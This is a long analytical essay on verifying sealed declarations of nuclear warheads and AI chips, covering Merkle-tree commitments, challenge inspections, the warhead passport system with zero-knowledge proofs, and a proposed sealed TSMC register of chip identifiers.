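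An entry-to-item check tests whether the declaration is correct. The inspector draws entry 3, drives to the second air base and looks for the warhead in container 3. If the container holds a dummy, the entry is false. To test whether the declaration is complete, the inspector uses an item-to-entry check, which starts from a warhead. The inspector finds the warhead in the shed and asks the host to open the entry for that place. The declaration has no such entry, so it is incomplete.

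Inspectors can check some items against entries at declared sites, for example by counting five warheads in a bunker for which the declaration lists only four. In an appendix in Göttsche and Glaser's collection *Toward Nuclear Disarmament*, Philippe suggests also letting inspectors into other parts of the site to look for undeclared weapons. Glaser points out in the same collection that the better such inspections work, the more a cheating host will have to rely on undeclared sites.

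The inspector needs another way to find items kept away from declared sites. Suppose American intelligence has located 30 weapon stores on its own, and all 30 are on the list. If a tenth of all stores were unlisted, the chance of this would be only about 4 per cent. The calculation assumes that unlisted stores are as easy to find as listed ones, but a host would leave out the stores it thought nobody could find.

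### Knowing where to look

According to *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2005 study, the main problem with discovering hidden stocks is that weapons are easy to conceal. Purpose-built nuclear bunkers are easy to recognise in satellite images, so a cheating state would use something like a warehouse in an industrial complex. A building the size of a house could hold hundreds of weapons. The weapons' radiation is detectable only within about 100 metres, and shielding shortens that distance. Ordinary vans could move the weapons without an escort.

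Secret production is much harder to hide. The committee estimates that a reactor making enough plutonium for ten weapons a year would give off about 250 megawatts of heat, which infrared sensors on satellites could detect. A centrifuge plant enriching enough uranium for ten weapons a year would be easier to disguise, because it needs only about as much floor space and power as a large commercial building. But any production programme needs many workers. South Africa's secret programme reportedly employed 1,000 people, though never more than 300 at once.

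Any of those people might reveal the secret. If each person who knew it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so in a given year, a plant with 300 workers would have a 26 per cent chance of exposure each year, compared with 1 per cent for a store known to ten people.

The National Academies committee found that American intelligence had discovered every known foreign weapons programme relatively early. This is encouraging, but the record leaves out any programme that nobody discovered. The committee was confident only about detecting production. It thought a state could keep existing weapons at hidden sites for many years, perhaps decades.

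### The challenge procedure

If the inspector does suspect a place, it can use the sealed map of North Korea to check whether the host listed it. Philippe and colleagues propose this procedure:

1. The United States sends North Korea the coordinates of the suspected site.
2. North Korea opens the leaf for that point and proves that it belongs to the published root.
3. If the leaf lists a site, both sides wait and plan a later inspection to check the entry.
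4. If the leaf reads "nothing here", a special inspection follows, and North Korea has to show that no banned activity is taking place there.

Philippe's appendix adds that the host only needs to disclose a listed site's location and can keep the other details sealed. The 2018 example entry would need one more layer to allow this, because it puts the site's coordinates in the same message as its type and status.

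Step 4 is the item-to-entry check. An absence proof covers only the list, so inspectors still have to go there and look.

North Korea could also refuse to open the leaf or admit the inspectors. The National Academies committee expected other countries to treat refusal as an admission of guilt if the challenger had presented a serious case. It added that an innocent host could use the inspection to clear its name and turn the criticism on its accuser.

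### When full declaration is the host's best choice

Philippe and colleagues conclude that the risk of exposure would make it in North Korea's interest to declare everything from the beginning. This depends on three premises:

1. The inspector is likely enough to suspect a hidden site.
2. The host will honour a challenge, and the inspection will find what is there.
3. Exposure costs the host more than concealment gains it.

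A simple calculation shows how much depends on each. Let an honest declaration be worth 0 to the host. A hidden store is worth G if it stays hidden, and exposure costs L. If the chance of exposure is p, hiding the store has an expected value of

```
(1 − p) × G − p × L
```

Hiding is worthwhile if p is less than G/(G + L). With G = 10 and L = 40, the threshold is 20 per cent. The table shows one case in which all three premises hold and three cases in which one fails.

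| Case | Chance of suspicion | Chance that an inspection then finds the store | Cost of exposure | Expected value of hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three premises hold | 60% | 90% | 40 | −17 |
| The site looks ordinary | 10% | 90% | 40 | +5.5 |
| The host can stall the inspectors | 60% | 20% | 40 | +4 |
| Exposure brings only mild penalties | 60% | 90% | 5 | +1.9 |

The numbers are invented, but each kind of failure is realistic. The warehouse is an example of a site that looks ordinary. The National Academies chapter describes a case of stalling, the American visits to Israel's Dimona reactor between 1961 and 1969. Scientists went about once a year, but from the start Israel kept them out of most key areas. In 1969 the two governments agreed to end the visits. The United States concluded that the reactor was part of a weapons programme, but never got the access that a challenge inspection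 is supposed to provide.

The United States cut off economic and military aid to Pakistan in 1977 and again in 1979 because of its nuclear programme, years before Pakistan could build a weapon, but Pakistan continued the programme. Neither Israel nor Pakistan had signed an agreement like the one proposed for North Korea, and breaching such an agreement might bring heavier penalties. Still, a government that thinks its survival depends on a few hidden warheads may set G so high that no realistic penalty would deter it.

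Sealing the list lowers G, which gives the host less reason to hide sites. Leaving a site off a readable list benefits the host partly because the adversary can't target it, but a sealed list also keeps the location secret for now. If that halves G to 5, hiding a site is worthwhile only when the chance of exposure is below about 11 per cent, down from 20. The warehouse, with a 9 per cent chance of exposure, would still be slightly worth hiding.

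The result also depends on how far ahead the host looks. A 2 per cent chance of exposure each year adds up to 33 per cent over 20 years, but only 10 per cent over five. A leader who expects to leave office in five years might take a risk that the state should not.

The argument is convincing for reactors and large enrichment plants if the penalties are serious. It is much weaker for a few dozen finished warheads, which would worry an inspector most after deep cuts.

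### Moving the warheads before inspectors arrive

A challenge inspection can give the host time to remove undeclared items. Under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wider inspection rights, the agency must give at least 24 hours' notice, and a van could empty a shed in less than an hour.

Unlike stored warheads, which leave few traces, enrichment and reprocessing plants leave particles that are hard to clean up. Inspectors can wipe filter paper along a wall and analyse the particles it collects. According to the National Academies chapter, the IAEA used this method to find plutonium in North Korea's reprocessing plant and highly enriched uranium in an Iranian centrifuge plant.

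To make undeclared items harder to move, the inspector could name the coordinates only when its team was ready to leave and satellites were already watching the site. The site would then have to halt movement, as in a routine inspection. If a truck left anyway, that would break the rules and give the inspectors a new place to look.

The same rule should apply to sites that turn out to be on the list. Under the procedure Philippe and colleagues propose, inspectors do not inspect a listed site immediately, so a host with more warheads there than it declared could remove the extra ones first. The freeze already forbids removing them, but inspectors would need a way to detect it.

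### Protecting the source of a suspicion

When an inspector asks to search a particular place, the host learns something about what the inspector knows. If only ten people know that an undeclared warhead is hidden in a shed, and the inspector asks to search that shed, the host can infer that one of the ten has probably talked. An intelligence agency might prefer to leave the warhead there rather than lose the source.

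The National Academies committee thought that a challenger could usually support its case with other evidence, such as commercial satellite pictures, without revealing the original source. This works better for a new building with an unusual fence than for a warehouse, which a cheating host would choose because it doesn't look suspicious.

The inspector could also hide a tip about the shed by asking about several places at once. If the inspector picked ten random points on the map out of 151,200, they would include the shed by chance only about once in 15,000 tries, so the host would know that the inspector had been told. If the inspector instead picked ten of 200 similar buildings that satellites had photographed, the ten would include the shed by chance one time in 20, and the host would be suspicious but couldn't be sure. The inspector would also have to inspect nine innocent buildings.

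### Listing too much

The procedure also gives the host a reason to list too many sites, because inspectors can make a special inspection of an unlisted site but have to wait to visit a listed one. North Korea could list 1,000 places when it had only 150 real sites, and mark the other 850 "storage site, no warheads". If the United States asked about a particular shed, it would find the shed on the list and have to wait. At one site a week, inspectors would need 19 years to visit them all.

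Over-declaration also has a drawback for the host, because it gives inspectors the right to visit every listed place. If the shed is listed as empty but holds a warhead, its entry is false, and a random sample of entries might select it. With one such entry among 1,000, though, random sampling would probably take years to find it. To limit delay, the parties could cap the number of sites or let the host list only places that hold or once held controlled items. They could also require the host to open a site's whole entry, including the number of warheads, as soon as someone challenged the site.

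A host might also list more weapons than it has. Suppose it owns 60 warheads and lists 70. It could later build ten more in secret, which would already have entries, or claim to have dismantled ten that never existed. An entry-to-item check can catch this if it happens before the host builds the extra warheads or claims to have dismantled them. Checking ten random entries at that stage would give an 81 per cent chance of selecting at least one of the ten false entries.

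Philippe's appendix in Göttsche and Glaser would let a host disguise the size of its arsenal by listing the same weapon more than once, as long as it opened only one of the duplicates. A cheating host could use that rule as an excuse to keep other entries sealed, so dummy entries marked "empty" are a safer way to hide the arsenal's size.

### Fishing expeditions and quotas

An inspector can abuse challenges too. If the United States could ask about all 400 possible weapon stores in the earlier satellite example, the opened leaves would show which ones were declared, and it would have most of a target list before visiting any site. Special inspections of the others would let it look around ordinary military bases.

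A quota limits both kinds of abuse. START I allowed each side up to ten inspections a year to count the warheads on missiles, with no more than two at any one base, according to the National Academies Press chapter. A sealed declaration would need separate quotas for questions about the map and special inspections, because a question alone can reveal a site.

Some treaties let member states block inspection requests. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a challenge inspection, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, and the inspection goes ahead unless enough other members oppose it. The nuclear test-ban treaty instead requires approval from 30 of the 51 members of its executive council. This makes requests easier to block, which protects the host from fishing but makes the second premise of the incentive argument less secure.

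A quota on challenges also makes hiding safer. If the inspector can challenge ten of the 400 places each year and has no reason to prefer any of them, a hidden store has a 2.5 per cent chance of being chosen in the first year and a 25 per cent chance over ten years. The parties could reduce this advantage by not counting challenges that uncover a violation, so that the inspector would use up its quota only on challenges that found nothing.

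### What the early seal adds

A seal doesn't help inspectors find an undeclared shed, but it limits how the host can explain one they do find. The sealed map already records "nothing here" at that location, and the host can't replace that entry. If the declaration were an ordinary confidential list, the host could claim that a clerk had left out a line and supply a corrected copy.

The host might still say that it moved the warhead there last week. The National Academies committee saw this as the likely excuse if weapons had no tags. Either tags or a freeze on movement would rule it out.

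The seal also protects an honest host. If the United States discovers a secret site that North Korea has already listed, North Korea can prove that it declared the site before it knew of the discovery. Without a seal, the Americans might suspect that North Korea added the site only after they discovered it.

### Sealed production records

Old records can show that an item is missing from the declaration even if investigators don't know where it is. The number of weapons of each type should equal the number assembled minus the number taken apart or used in tests. To hide ten weapons, a state has to alter its records to show that it never built them, or that it dismantled or exploded them years ago. Investigators can often detect recent changes to paper records, but the National Academies committee warned that electronic records may be impossible to authenticate.

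A state could falsify its records before sealing them, but it would have to do so without knowing what evidence might emerge later. Once the records were sealed, it couldn't change them to match that evidence. A defector might contradict them, or another country might find an old satellite picture of trucks leaving the assembly plant in a month when the records show no activity.

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Warhead Verification Demonstration* (2023) shows how such records might be used. The team built mock American and Russian inventories and used past locations and shipments to identify individual warheads. One side could then challenge the other to open selected data. Glaser and Philippe similarly point out that a state that seals its records early can later show a declared warhead's "provenance", or where it has been, but would have no such history for a warhead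 it had left out of those records.

Inspectors can also check production records against physical evidence, a practice called nuclear archaeology. In a reactor with a graphite core, neutrons change the impurities in the graphite, so inspectors can estimate from a sample how much plutonium the reactor has made over its life. The National Academies chapter reports a possible error of only 2 per cent. The nine such reactors at Hanford in the United States reportedly made 76.4 tons, so an error of that size would be about 1.5 tons, nearly 200 times the 8 kilograms that the IAEA considers enough for a first weapon. The chapter notes that in 2005 nobody had developed a comparable method for heavy-water reactors. A state that sealed false records for one of those would still have run the risk that a later method could expose them.

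Inspectors can also use cylinders of depleted uranium, the waste from enrichment, to tell when a plant filled them and whether it was making weapons-grade uranium at the time. If the state had sealed a numbered list of its cylinders, inspectors could draw some at random and compare each with its entry. These checks are possible only if the evidence survives, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Verifying Baseline Declarations of Nuclear Warheads and Materials* recommends preserving the records, materials and facilities for this purpose.

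South Africa had built six nuclear weapons. According to the National Academies chapter, IAEA inspectors used the original production records to recalculate the enrichment plant's output for each day it had run. Their figure matched the declared stock of highly enriched uranium to within 25 kilograms, about 5 per cent of the total. The official accounts had understated how much of the fissile isotope uranium-235 remained in the waste, and samples from the waste cylinders supported the recalculation. An honest state can therefore seal records that contain mistakes, so inspectors shouldn't treat every mismatch as cheating.

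Records of a state's total material don't show how many weapons it has made. In the chapter's example, a state has 500 kilograms of plutonium and declares that all of it is in 100 weapons, or 5 kilograms each. If each weapon contains 4 kilograms instead, the state has enough left for 25 hidden ones. States consider the amount per weapon highly secret, so the committee suggests declaring this figure in sealed form and opening it only if arsenals become very small.

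Even with accurate records, a state could hide some weapons. The committee put the likely error at no less than 2 per cent for plutonium and 4 per cent for highly enriched uranium. A state can't safely hide that much, because the inspector's estimate might be close to the truth. Suppose a state has 100 tons and the inspector's estimate is accurate to within 2 tons. If the state hid 0.4 tons, it would escape statistical detection 94 per cent of the time, but if it hid the full 2 tons, it would escape only about half the time. The earlier estimates of hundreds of weapons for Russia and tens for China rest on this kind of calculation. The committee put the United States in the same range as Russia, and Britain and France in the same range as China.

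## Keeping a sealed inventory up to date

A root describes the inventory on the day the host publishes the root. Suppose the host seals its four lines on 1 March and sends warhead 4 to a depot for a new battery in June. In July an inspector draws line 4, goes to the second air base and finds an empty space in the bunker. The line was true in March, but the inspector can't tell it from a false one, because a host that had never kept a warhead there could also claim to have moved it.

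Warheads change often enough that a sealed inventory needs regular updates. Brown (2023), in *Demonstrating a Warhead Tracking System*, gives an invented but realistic record for a Russian cruise-missile warhead, with 27 events in under five years, including five changes of site and the removal of two parts that wear out. Pomper, Alberque and colleagues (2022), in *Everything Counts*, write that Russian warhead trains may take roundabout routes and stop at several sites, where satellites can't see what the trains load or unload. They conclude that a treaty should track movements instead of relying on a declaration once or twice a year.

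The host could publish a new root on fixed dates, keep an append-only log, or keep a separate chain of commitments for each item.

### New roots at fixed dates

Under earlier US-Russian treaties, the parties reported significant changes to the baseline declaration and exchanged the full data again each year. With a sealed inventory, the host would instead send a new root at regular intervals, such as every six months. If each warhead moves twice a year on average, at random times, about a tenth of the locations will be wrong after 19 days. Inspectors would have to visit soon after each new root, or the host would have to send a sealed notice of every move.

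Nothing connects one root to the next, so the host could leave warhead 4 off the July list, and an inspector who opened only other lines wouldn't notice. On the North Korean map, the inspector can at least ask for the same point under both roots.

The host should also use fresh salts for each update, because with the old ones every unchanged branch of the tree keeps its old hash. An inspector who opened the same point on the map under both the old and new roots would receive 18 hashes each time, the last of which covers the other half of the grid. If that hash was the same in both proofs, the inspector would know that nothing in that half had changed. Fresh salts hide this, but they also prevent an honest host from easily showing that most of its list is unchanged.

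### A log that only grows

With an append-only log, the host adds new entries but never edits old ones. When warhead 4 leaves for the depot, the host appends a line recording the move, publishes a new root and proves that the new tree still contains all the old entries. The public logs of website security certificates work this way.

Suppose the log behind the eight-entry tree from earlier had only four entries at first, so its root was h1234. After adding four more, the host publishes R = H(h1234 ‖ h5678) and sends the inspector h5678. The inspector appends this to the old root, hashes the pair and checks that the result is R. If the host had changed any of the first four entries, the check would fail.

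If the old log had six entries, the host would send h1234, h56 and h78. The inspector would compute the old root from the first two and the new root from all three. For a log with a million entries, such a proof needs about 20 hashes. If several countries act as inspectors, they should compare the roots they receive, because the host could keep a different log for each.

The log preserves past entries but doesn't show which are still current. To prove that warhead 4 is still at the depot, the host has to show that no later entry concerns it, and the later entries are sealed. A log therefore works best for a list that mostly grows, such as one that gains batches of chip identifiers.

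### A chain for each item

In a chain, each new entry for warhead 4 contains the hash of the warhead's previous entry. The host can open one entry and then lead the inspector back through the warhead's history.

| Remedy | What connects the new record to the old one | What sealed entries can still hide |
|---|---|---|
| New root at fixed dates | Nothing, unless the host opens the same item under both roots | Changes between the dates, and items that have dropped off the list |
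| Append-only log | A short proof that every old entry is still there | Which entries concern the same item, and which of them is the latest |
| Chain for each item | The previous entry's hash, inside the new entry | Whether the item has a second chain |

The host could combine the methods by adding every chain entry to a log and publishing a fresh map of current locations twice a year.

### The warhead passport

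Perry and his co-author, Daniil Zhukov, build their system on chains. They call the chain for one warhead its passport, after the paper passports that used to accompany Russian warheads from the factory to dismantlement. The United States helped Russia secure its warheads from 1995 to 2013, and the two countries developed AICMS, the database that replaced the paper passports. In their 2022 report, Pomper and colleagues proposed turning such records into commitments.

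The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) demonstrated the system on 13 December 2022, with State Department funding, to 25 people from the White House, government departments, national laboratories and elsewhere. The team used the mock inventories described earlier, with 50 passports in total. Perry's paper dates the report to 2021 and the demonstration to 2023, apparently by mistake.

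Each passport entry records one event, such as a move or a repair, in 11 fields:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Date and time | When the event happened |
| Location | The site |
| Status | For example active, in reserve or awaiting dismantlement |
| Secondary component | The identifier of the warhead's second stage |
| Limited-life component 1 | The identifier of the tritium bottle |
| Limited-life component 2 | The identifier of the battery |
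| Operation | For example transport, repair or a change of custody |
| Personnel | Who was responsible |
| Exception | Whether the event broke a rule |
| Reason for exception | The host's explanation |
| Previous hash | The commitment to this warhead's previous entry |

The host hashes each field with its own salt, makes the hashes the leaves of a small Merkle tree and sends the root to the inspector. Eleven fields need a tree with 16 leaves, so the host can reveal a single field by sending its value, its salt and four hashes from the tree.

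As described earlier, a keyed function (PRF) produces each salt from the host's secret key k, the entry's number i and the field's number j:

```
salt(i, j) = PRF(k, (i, j))
```

The entry numbers must never repeat. Perry describes i as the number of an update within one passport, but if every passport started at 1, the third entries of all the warheads would share their salts. Opening the location in one would let the inspector guess the location in all the others. The host can avoid this by numbering its entries in a single sequence across the inventory.

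### Proving that an update obeys the rules

The host could record an impossible move, such as a warhead crossing Russia in ten minutes, and the inspector would learn of it only by opening the right fields. Perry therefore requires every update to include a zero-knowledge proof that the new entry follows from the previous one under agreed rules, without revealing either entry.

The rules come from discussions with retired American officials who had worked with the two countries' databases. Among them are:

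- The time must not be earlier than in the previous entry.
- The location, status and operation must come from agreed lists.
- A journey between two sites must take an agreed length of time.
- On the American side, a transfer of custody must name two different people.
- On the Russian side, when a crew removes a limited-life component, at least one of the two component fields must be empty.

To make a proof, the parties write the rules as a computer program that takes two entries and outputs yes or no. Software then breaks the program into about 23 million simple equations. If the entries obey the rules and match their hashes, all the equations hold. The host fills in the secret values and must convince the inspector that every equation holds without showing the values.

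It does this by encoding the equations as polynomials, which can be drawn as curves on a graph. Two of these curves are identical if every equation holds, but meet at only a limited number of points if any equation fails. Comparing them at one random point will therefore almost certainly expose a false claim. The method, called a zk-SNARK, compares disguised values, so the inspector learns only that the curves agree.

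The host must not know the random point, or it could draw two different curves that meet there. The parties generate the point in disguised form during a setup phase and must then destroy the original. If the host ran the setup alone, it could keep the point and forge proofs indefinitely. Both sides should therefore contribute secret random values, because the host then can't recover the point as long as the inspector destroys its share. Perry's method also needs a new setup whenever the program changes, so adding a base to the list of permitted locations could mean repeating the setup.

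The proof also doesn't stop the host from writing two conflicting updates that follow the same earlier commitment. The inspector can't see which commitment an update follows, since that would reveal which updates concern the same warhead. The host could therefore record warhead 4 as going to the depot in one update and staying in its bunker in the other, then later open whichever suited it. An inspector would notice only after opening the "previous hash" field in both.

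Perry doesn't describe a safeguard against this, but digital currencies use one to stop people from spending the same coin twice. In a sealed inventory, each update would carry a tag computed from the host's secret key and the previous commitment, with a proof that the host had computed it correctly. The tag would look random, but two updates that followed the same commitment would have the same tag.

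### A repair in Texas and a blizzard in Russia

Perry illustrates the normal procedure with a warhead at Pantex, the plant in Texas that assembles and dismantles American warheads:

1. The United States marks the warhead as inactive and sends Russia a commitment to this update, with a proof.
2. Russia checks the proof and stores the commitment.
3. When the maintenance is finished, the United States sends a second commitment and proof.
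4. Months later, Russia asks for the location and operation in the second update.
5. The United States opens those two fields and the "previous hash" field, with an inclusion proof.

Russia now knows that a warhead had maintenance at Pantex, and which earlier commitment the update follows. According to Perry, Russia also knows that the earlier entry says "inactive" and "Pantex", although nobody has opened it, because the treaty rules restrict how neighbouring entries can differ. But the American rules listed in the paper's appendix don't forbid a change of location without a transport, or require a warhead to be inactive before maintenance. A treaty would have to add both rules. The first is essential because without it, a warhead could move from one base to another between two inventory checks with no transport recorded.

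In the second example, Russia sends a warhead by train from Trekhgorny to Komsomolsk-na-Amure. The rules allow 72 to 80 hours, but a blizzard buries the tracks and the train arrives a day late. Russia can't prove that the update follows the rules, so it marks the entry as an exception, proves that it has done so, and opens the exception and the explanation. The United States can accept the explanation or take it to a joint commission.

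An honest host needs an option like this, but a dishonest one could use a blizzard as an excuse for a 24-hour stop at a secret workshop. The proof in this example shows only that Russia claims an exception. It would be safer for Russia to prove that the entry still obeys every other rule, and to reveal the dates and locations of the journey after an agreed delay. The United States could then compare them with weather records and satellite pictures.

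### Running times and sizes

Perry tested a full prototype on 92 Russian and 59 American cases, using a rented server with 64 gigabytes of memory. The host spent about four and a half minutes computing the values for each proof and almost 33 minutes producing it. The inspector could check each 384-byte proof in about 23 milliseconds.

Opening fields was much faster. The prototype took about 0.6 seconds to produce an inclusion proof and less than 0.1 seconds to check one. The proofs averaged 346 bytes.

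Perry calculates that an inspector who received 10,000 updates a day for 30 years would need to store only 22.3 gigabytes. The host would need about 260 servers to prove those updates, because one server can prove only about 38 a day. There would probably be far fewer updates, though. If 5,000 warheads each had as many events as the one in Brown's example, the host would make about 77 updates a day, and two servers would be enough.

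Most of the computation comes from combining an American and a Russian hash function, neither of which suits this kind of proof. Perry suggests replacing them with a newer function such as Poseidon, which can need over 200 times fewer equations than SHA-256 for the same task. But the two governments would have to trust a function that neither has adopted as its standard.

The prototype handles only two countries, and its locations and rules are partly invented. Brown reports that the technical leader, William Moon, was asked at the demonstration about red-teaming, in which experts try to defeat a system, and said it would be necessary but would probably come later.

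### What the timing of updates reveals

Perry requires the host to commit to an update as soon as the event occurs. The inspector can't read the update but knows when it arrived. If a satellite sees a train at a rail transfer point at noon and three updates arrive within the hour, those updates probably concern that train. If the number of updates rises from the usual 77 a day to 700, the inspector can guess that the host is dispersing its weapons.

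Perry concedes part of this in a footnote. An observer could link two updates with certainty if only one warhead was active and every warhead was visible. Perry calls these conditions unrealistic but accepts that satellite pictures could support a suspected link.

The CNS team preferred a delay. According to Brown, Moon expected hashes to follow 30 to 90 days after each event. In *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail*, Pomper, Moon and colleagues (2024) suggest waiting at least 30 days before sharing any data. They base this on Russia's former practice of giving the United States the dates of warhead shipments 30 days afterwards.

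But delaying the commitment weakens it. Suppose inspectors find a fifth warhead at the second air base on 10 June. If the host doesn't have to commit to June's events until July, it can still write an entry saying the warhead arrived on 9 June. The host should therefore commit to each entry soon after the event and wait until later to open it.

To hide how busy it is, the host could send a batch of exactly 500 commitments every midnight. On a day with 77 real events, the other 423 could record routine inventory checks, which the rules already allow. Each check would need its own proof, so the host would need about 13 servers instead of two. It would also have to choose a batch size large enough for a crisis, because suddenly sending 1,000 commitments would reveal the crisis.

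### What one open field reveals about others

The treaty rules that make updates checkable also help the inspector guess what sealed entries contain. In one of Perry's examples, the host opens an entry's location, operation, tritium bottle and battery fields, and its link to the previous entry. The operation is the removal of a component, and the battery field is empty. The inspector can infer that the previous entry has the same location and tritium bottle, and that the warhead still had its battery then.

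Such inferences can cover many entries. The warhead in Brown's example gains 11 passport entries during more than three years at one bomber base. If the host opened the location in one of those entries and the links and operations in the others, the inspector could infer the location in all 11. Before agreeing to a challenge, the host should work out everything the inspector could infer by combining the answer with fields already opened, even years earlier. Pomper and colleagues also want the parties to limit how often they can ask and how recent the data can be.

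### Records without warheads, and warheads without records

The proofs show that a passport is consistent, but a host could write a consistent passport for a warhead that doesn't exist. It could invent 100 warheads, record moves between real bases at plausible speeds and battery changes on schedule, and then record the warheads as dismantled to meet a treaty target. A real warhead without a passport would produce no commitments, so no proof would fail.

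Perry's main answer is that the data would come from databases that both countries already need to keep accurate. Yet even an honestly kept database may be wrong about what is in a container. At the demonstration, Moon explained that Russian crews don't open containers to check for a warhead. An official signs for the warhead when it goes into the container, and it stays there during transport and storage.

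The inspector can also test the records against its own intelligence. If a satellite photographed a shipment leaving an assembly plant, the inspector can ask when a particular warhead left and see whether the dates match. Moon compared this to the game Battleship and said even old intelligence would be useful. The host doesn't know what the inspector has seen, so inventing 100 warheads would be risky. But such questions are much less useful for exposing a warhead that was left out of the records.

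Pomper and colleagues call omitted warheads the most important risk of the method. They argue that a few missing warheads would matter little at current stockpile levels, and that hiding many would require the host to run a second database, which would be expensive and complicate its own audits. That is plausible for 500 warheads, but a host hiding only ten could go back to paper passports to track them, and ten would matter after deep cuts.

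In the 2024 paper, Pomper and colleagues propose checking the passports against a second source. The host would fit sensors to the trucks, railcars, forklifts and gates that handle warheads. The sensors would record routes and door openings without transmitting anything, and inspectors would later compare the recordings with the passports. If a passport showed a warhead leaving a bunker at noon, the recordings from the gate and the truck should match. A commercial route sensor costs about 50 dollars, so equipping 2,000 vehicles would cost about 100,000 dollars, plus the cost of protecting the sensors from tampering.

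To fake a journey, the host would then have to falsify several sets of data consistently. It could avoid the sensors by using an undeclared truck, but Pomper and colleagues argue that warheads need special lifting gear, guards and climate control, so a state could hardly keep even one outside the monitored system for long without being noticed. The National Academies committee takes nearly the opposite view, that a state could hide existing weapons for decades.

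The two judgements rest on different assumptions. Pomper and colleagues describe how Russia and the United States handle warheads now, under strict safety rules. A government that had decided to cheat might relax those rules for ten warheads. If it moved them with a small crew and an unmarked van, the sensors would have nothing to record.

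## A sealed register of AI chip identifiers

A government that wants to hide ten warheads also keeps the records of how many it has built. For most owners of AI chips, however, another company made the chips and has its own list of them. An inspector could compare that list with the owner's declaration and learn that a chip is missing from the declaration without having to find the chip first.

The comparison needs two registers. A maker's register lists every chip a factory has produced. It only grows, and it doesn't show where a chip is now. An owner's register lists every chip a company or state holds and where each one is kept, so it changes whenever the owner buys, moves or scraps one. The owner's register is a declaration, like the four-line list of warheads. The maker's register is more like the production records that a nuclear state might seal, except that the host doesn't write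 it.

### An identifier burned into the silicon

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips for Nvidia and other designers. In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, Naci Cankaya proposes that TSMC seal its records of these chips. TSMC would build a Merkle tree from the identifiers of the chips it has made and publish a new root each time it added a batch. The post dates from December 2025 or later, because it lists a smuggling case from that month among several recent ones.

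The proposed identifier is the Electronic Chip ID, or ECID. A factory makes chips on silicon wafers, processes the wafers in groups called lots, and cuts each wafer into chips, or dies. An ECID typically gives the lot, the wafer and the die's position on the wafer. The factory burns it into fuses on the die while testing the wafer, before the die is packaged. An inspector can later read it by connecting an adapter to test pins on the circuit board, without opening the package.

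The fuses are hard to forge because a blown fuse can't be restored. If a blown fuse counts as 1, a die with the bits 0101 can become 0111 or 1101, but never 0011. A smuggler might still blow fuses until the identifier matched another real chip's. The maker can prevent this by also burning in a count of the identifier's intact fuses, in binary. Blowing more fuses in the identifier lowers the true count, while blowing fuses in the recorded count can only raise it, so the two no longer agree.

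To write a number of their choice, smugglers would have to open the package, rebuild the fuses with a focused ion beam and reseal it. Cankaya argues that a laboratory could find traces of this tampering, though he knows of no published work that tests for the acid residues it leaves.

### Sealing the record before a dispute

Cankaya worries that someone inside TSMC could alter its records. In August 2025 Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former employees, on suspicion of stealing secrets about the company's newest manufacturing process. Investigators found that they had taken more than 1,000 photos of confidential material on TSMC screens. An insider with the right access could delete the entries for chips that smugglers had diverted. If TSMC had already published a root, the altered database would no longer match it.

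Outsiders are also more likely to believe a root that TSMC publishes before anyone has a reason to dispute it. Suppose the United States and China agree in 2029 to count their chips, and TSMC then produces a list of everything it made in 2025. Either government could suspect that the other had pressured the company. A root published in 2026 would show that nobody had changed the list since then.

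The proposal assumes that TSMC has such a list. Cankaya writes in one place that the company "most definitely" has one and in another that it does "in all likelihood". He infers this because the ECID standard has existed since 2013 and factories need to trace faults, but he cites no TSMC document. A company that sells wafers for thousands of dollars each very likely knows which ones it has made. But a usable register also needs to show which dies passed their tests and went into products, and the chip's designer or a testing contractor may hold part of that record. If so, they would have to seal their records too.

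### What a root can give away

Cankaya writes that the commitment "reveals no sensitive info". This is true only if TSMC takes some precautions that he doesn't mention.

An ECID is easy to guess because it has a regular structure. Suppose a lot number has six letters or digits, and each lot has 25 wafers with 60 dies each. If TSMC published one root per lot and listed every die in a standard order, the whole tree would depend only on the lot number. There are about 2.2 billion possible lot numbers, and building a tree for each takes about 3,000 hashes. A machine that computes 100 million hashes a second could try them all in 18 hours and identify every lot from its root.

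Leaving out the dies that failed their tests would make this much harder, since an outsider would also have to guess which ones had failed. But each opened entry could then reveal roughly what share of the dies had worked, a figure that chipmakers guard closely. The inclusion proof for one die contains a hash of the next die on the list, and then hashes of groups of two, four, eight and so on. An inspector who knows the wafer could try different combinations of neighbouring dies until these hashes matched, which would show which dies were missing from the list.

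A separate secret salt for each entry prevents both attacks, but it means inspectors need TSMC's help to check a chip. A customs officer who finds a crate of processors can read their identifiers but can't check them against the root until TSMC supplies the salts and inclusion proofs. The officer also has to tell TSMC which chips are under investigation. In a crisis over Taiwan, TSMC might be unable or unwilling to answer.

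TSMC could reduce this dependence by giving buyers the salt and proof for each chip they buy, so that honest owners could open their own entries. That wouldn't help with smuggled chips, because smugglers would throw the data away. For those, TSMC could split a copy of its records among several custodians so that none of them could read it alone. The identifiers and salts of 20 million chips would take up less than two gigabytes.

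The timing of the roots can also reveal how fast TSMC is producing chips. If it published four in March and eight in June, competitors might guess that output had doubled. Cankaya suggests keeping the size of each batch secret, but an outsider could estimate it by comparing the number of roots in a quarter with the company's reported revenue. It would be safer for TSMC to publish one root on the first of every month, each for a separate tree padded to the same size with dummy entries.

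Even a careless schedule might reveal little that is new. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, already estimates the supply of chip components from TSMC's revenue for each generation of wafers and from figures on packaging and memory. It inferred a total output of about 2 million for Nvidia's H200, partly from an American rule that capped exports to China at half of US sales and a Bloomberg report that shipments to China could reach 1 million. But such estimates are approximate, and a root for every batch would give competitors a more frequent signal.

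### False records and chips made elsewhere

TSMC could also seal a false list. Cankaya calls this threat "somewhat contrived". A chip would be missing from the first record only if someone had ordered it secretly before governments had much reason to want secret chips, and TSMC had cooperated without any employee speaking out.

This argument is good for chips made in 2022 but weaker for later ones. Once a register exists, a state planning a secret data centre has a clear reason to keep new chips out of it. Inspectors would therefore need to check new batches as the factory makes them, for example by counting the wafers that enter and leave.

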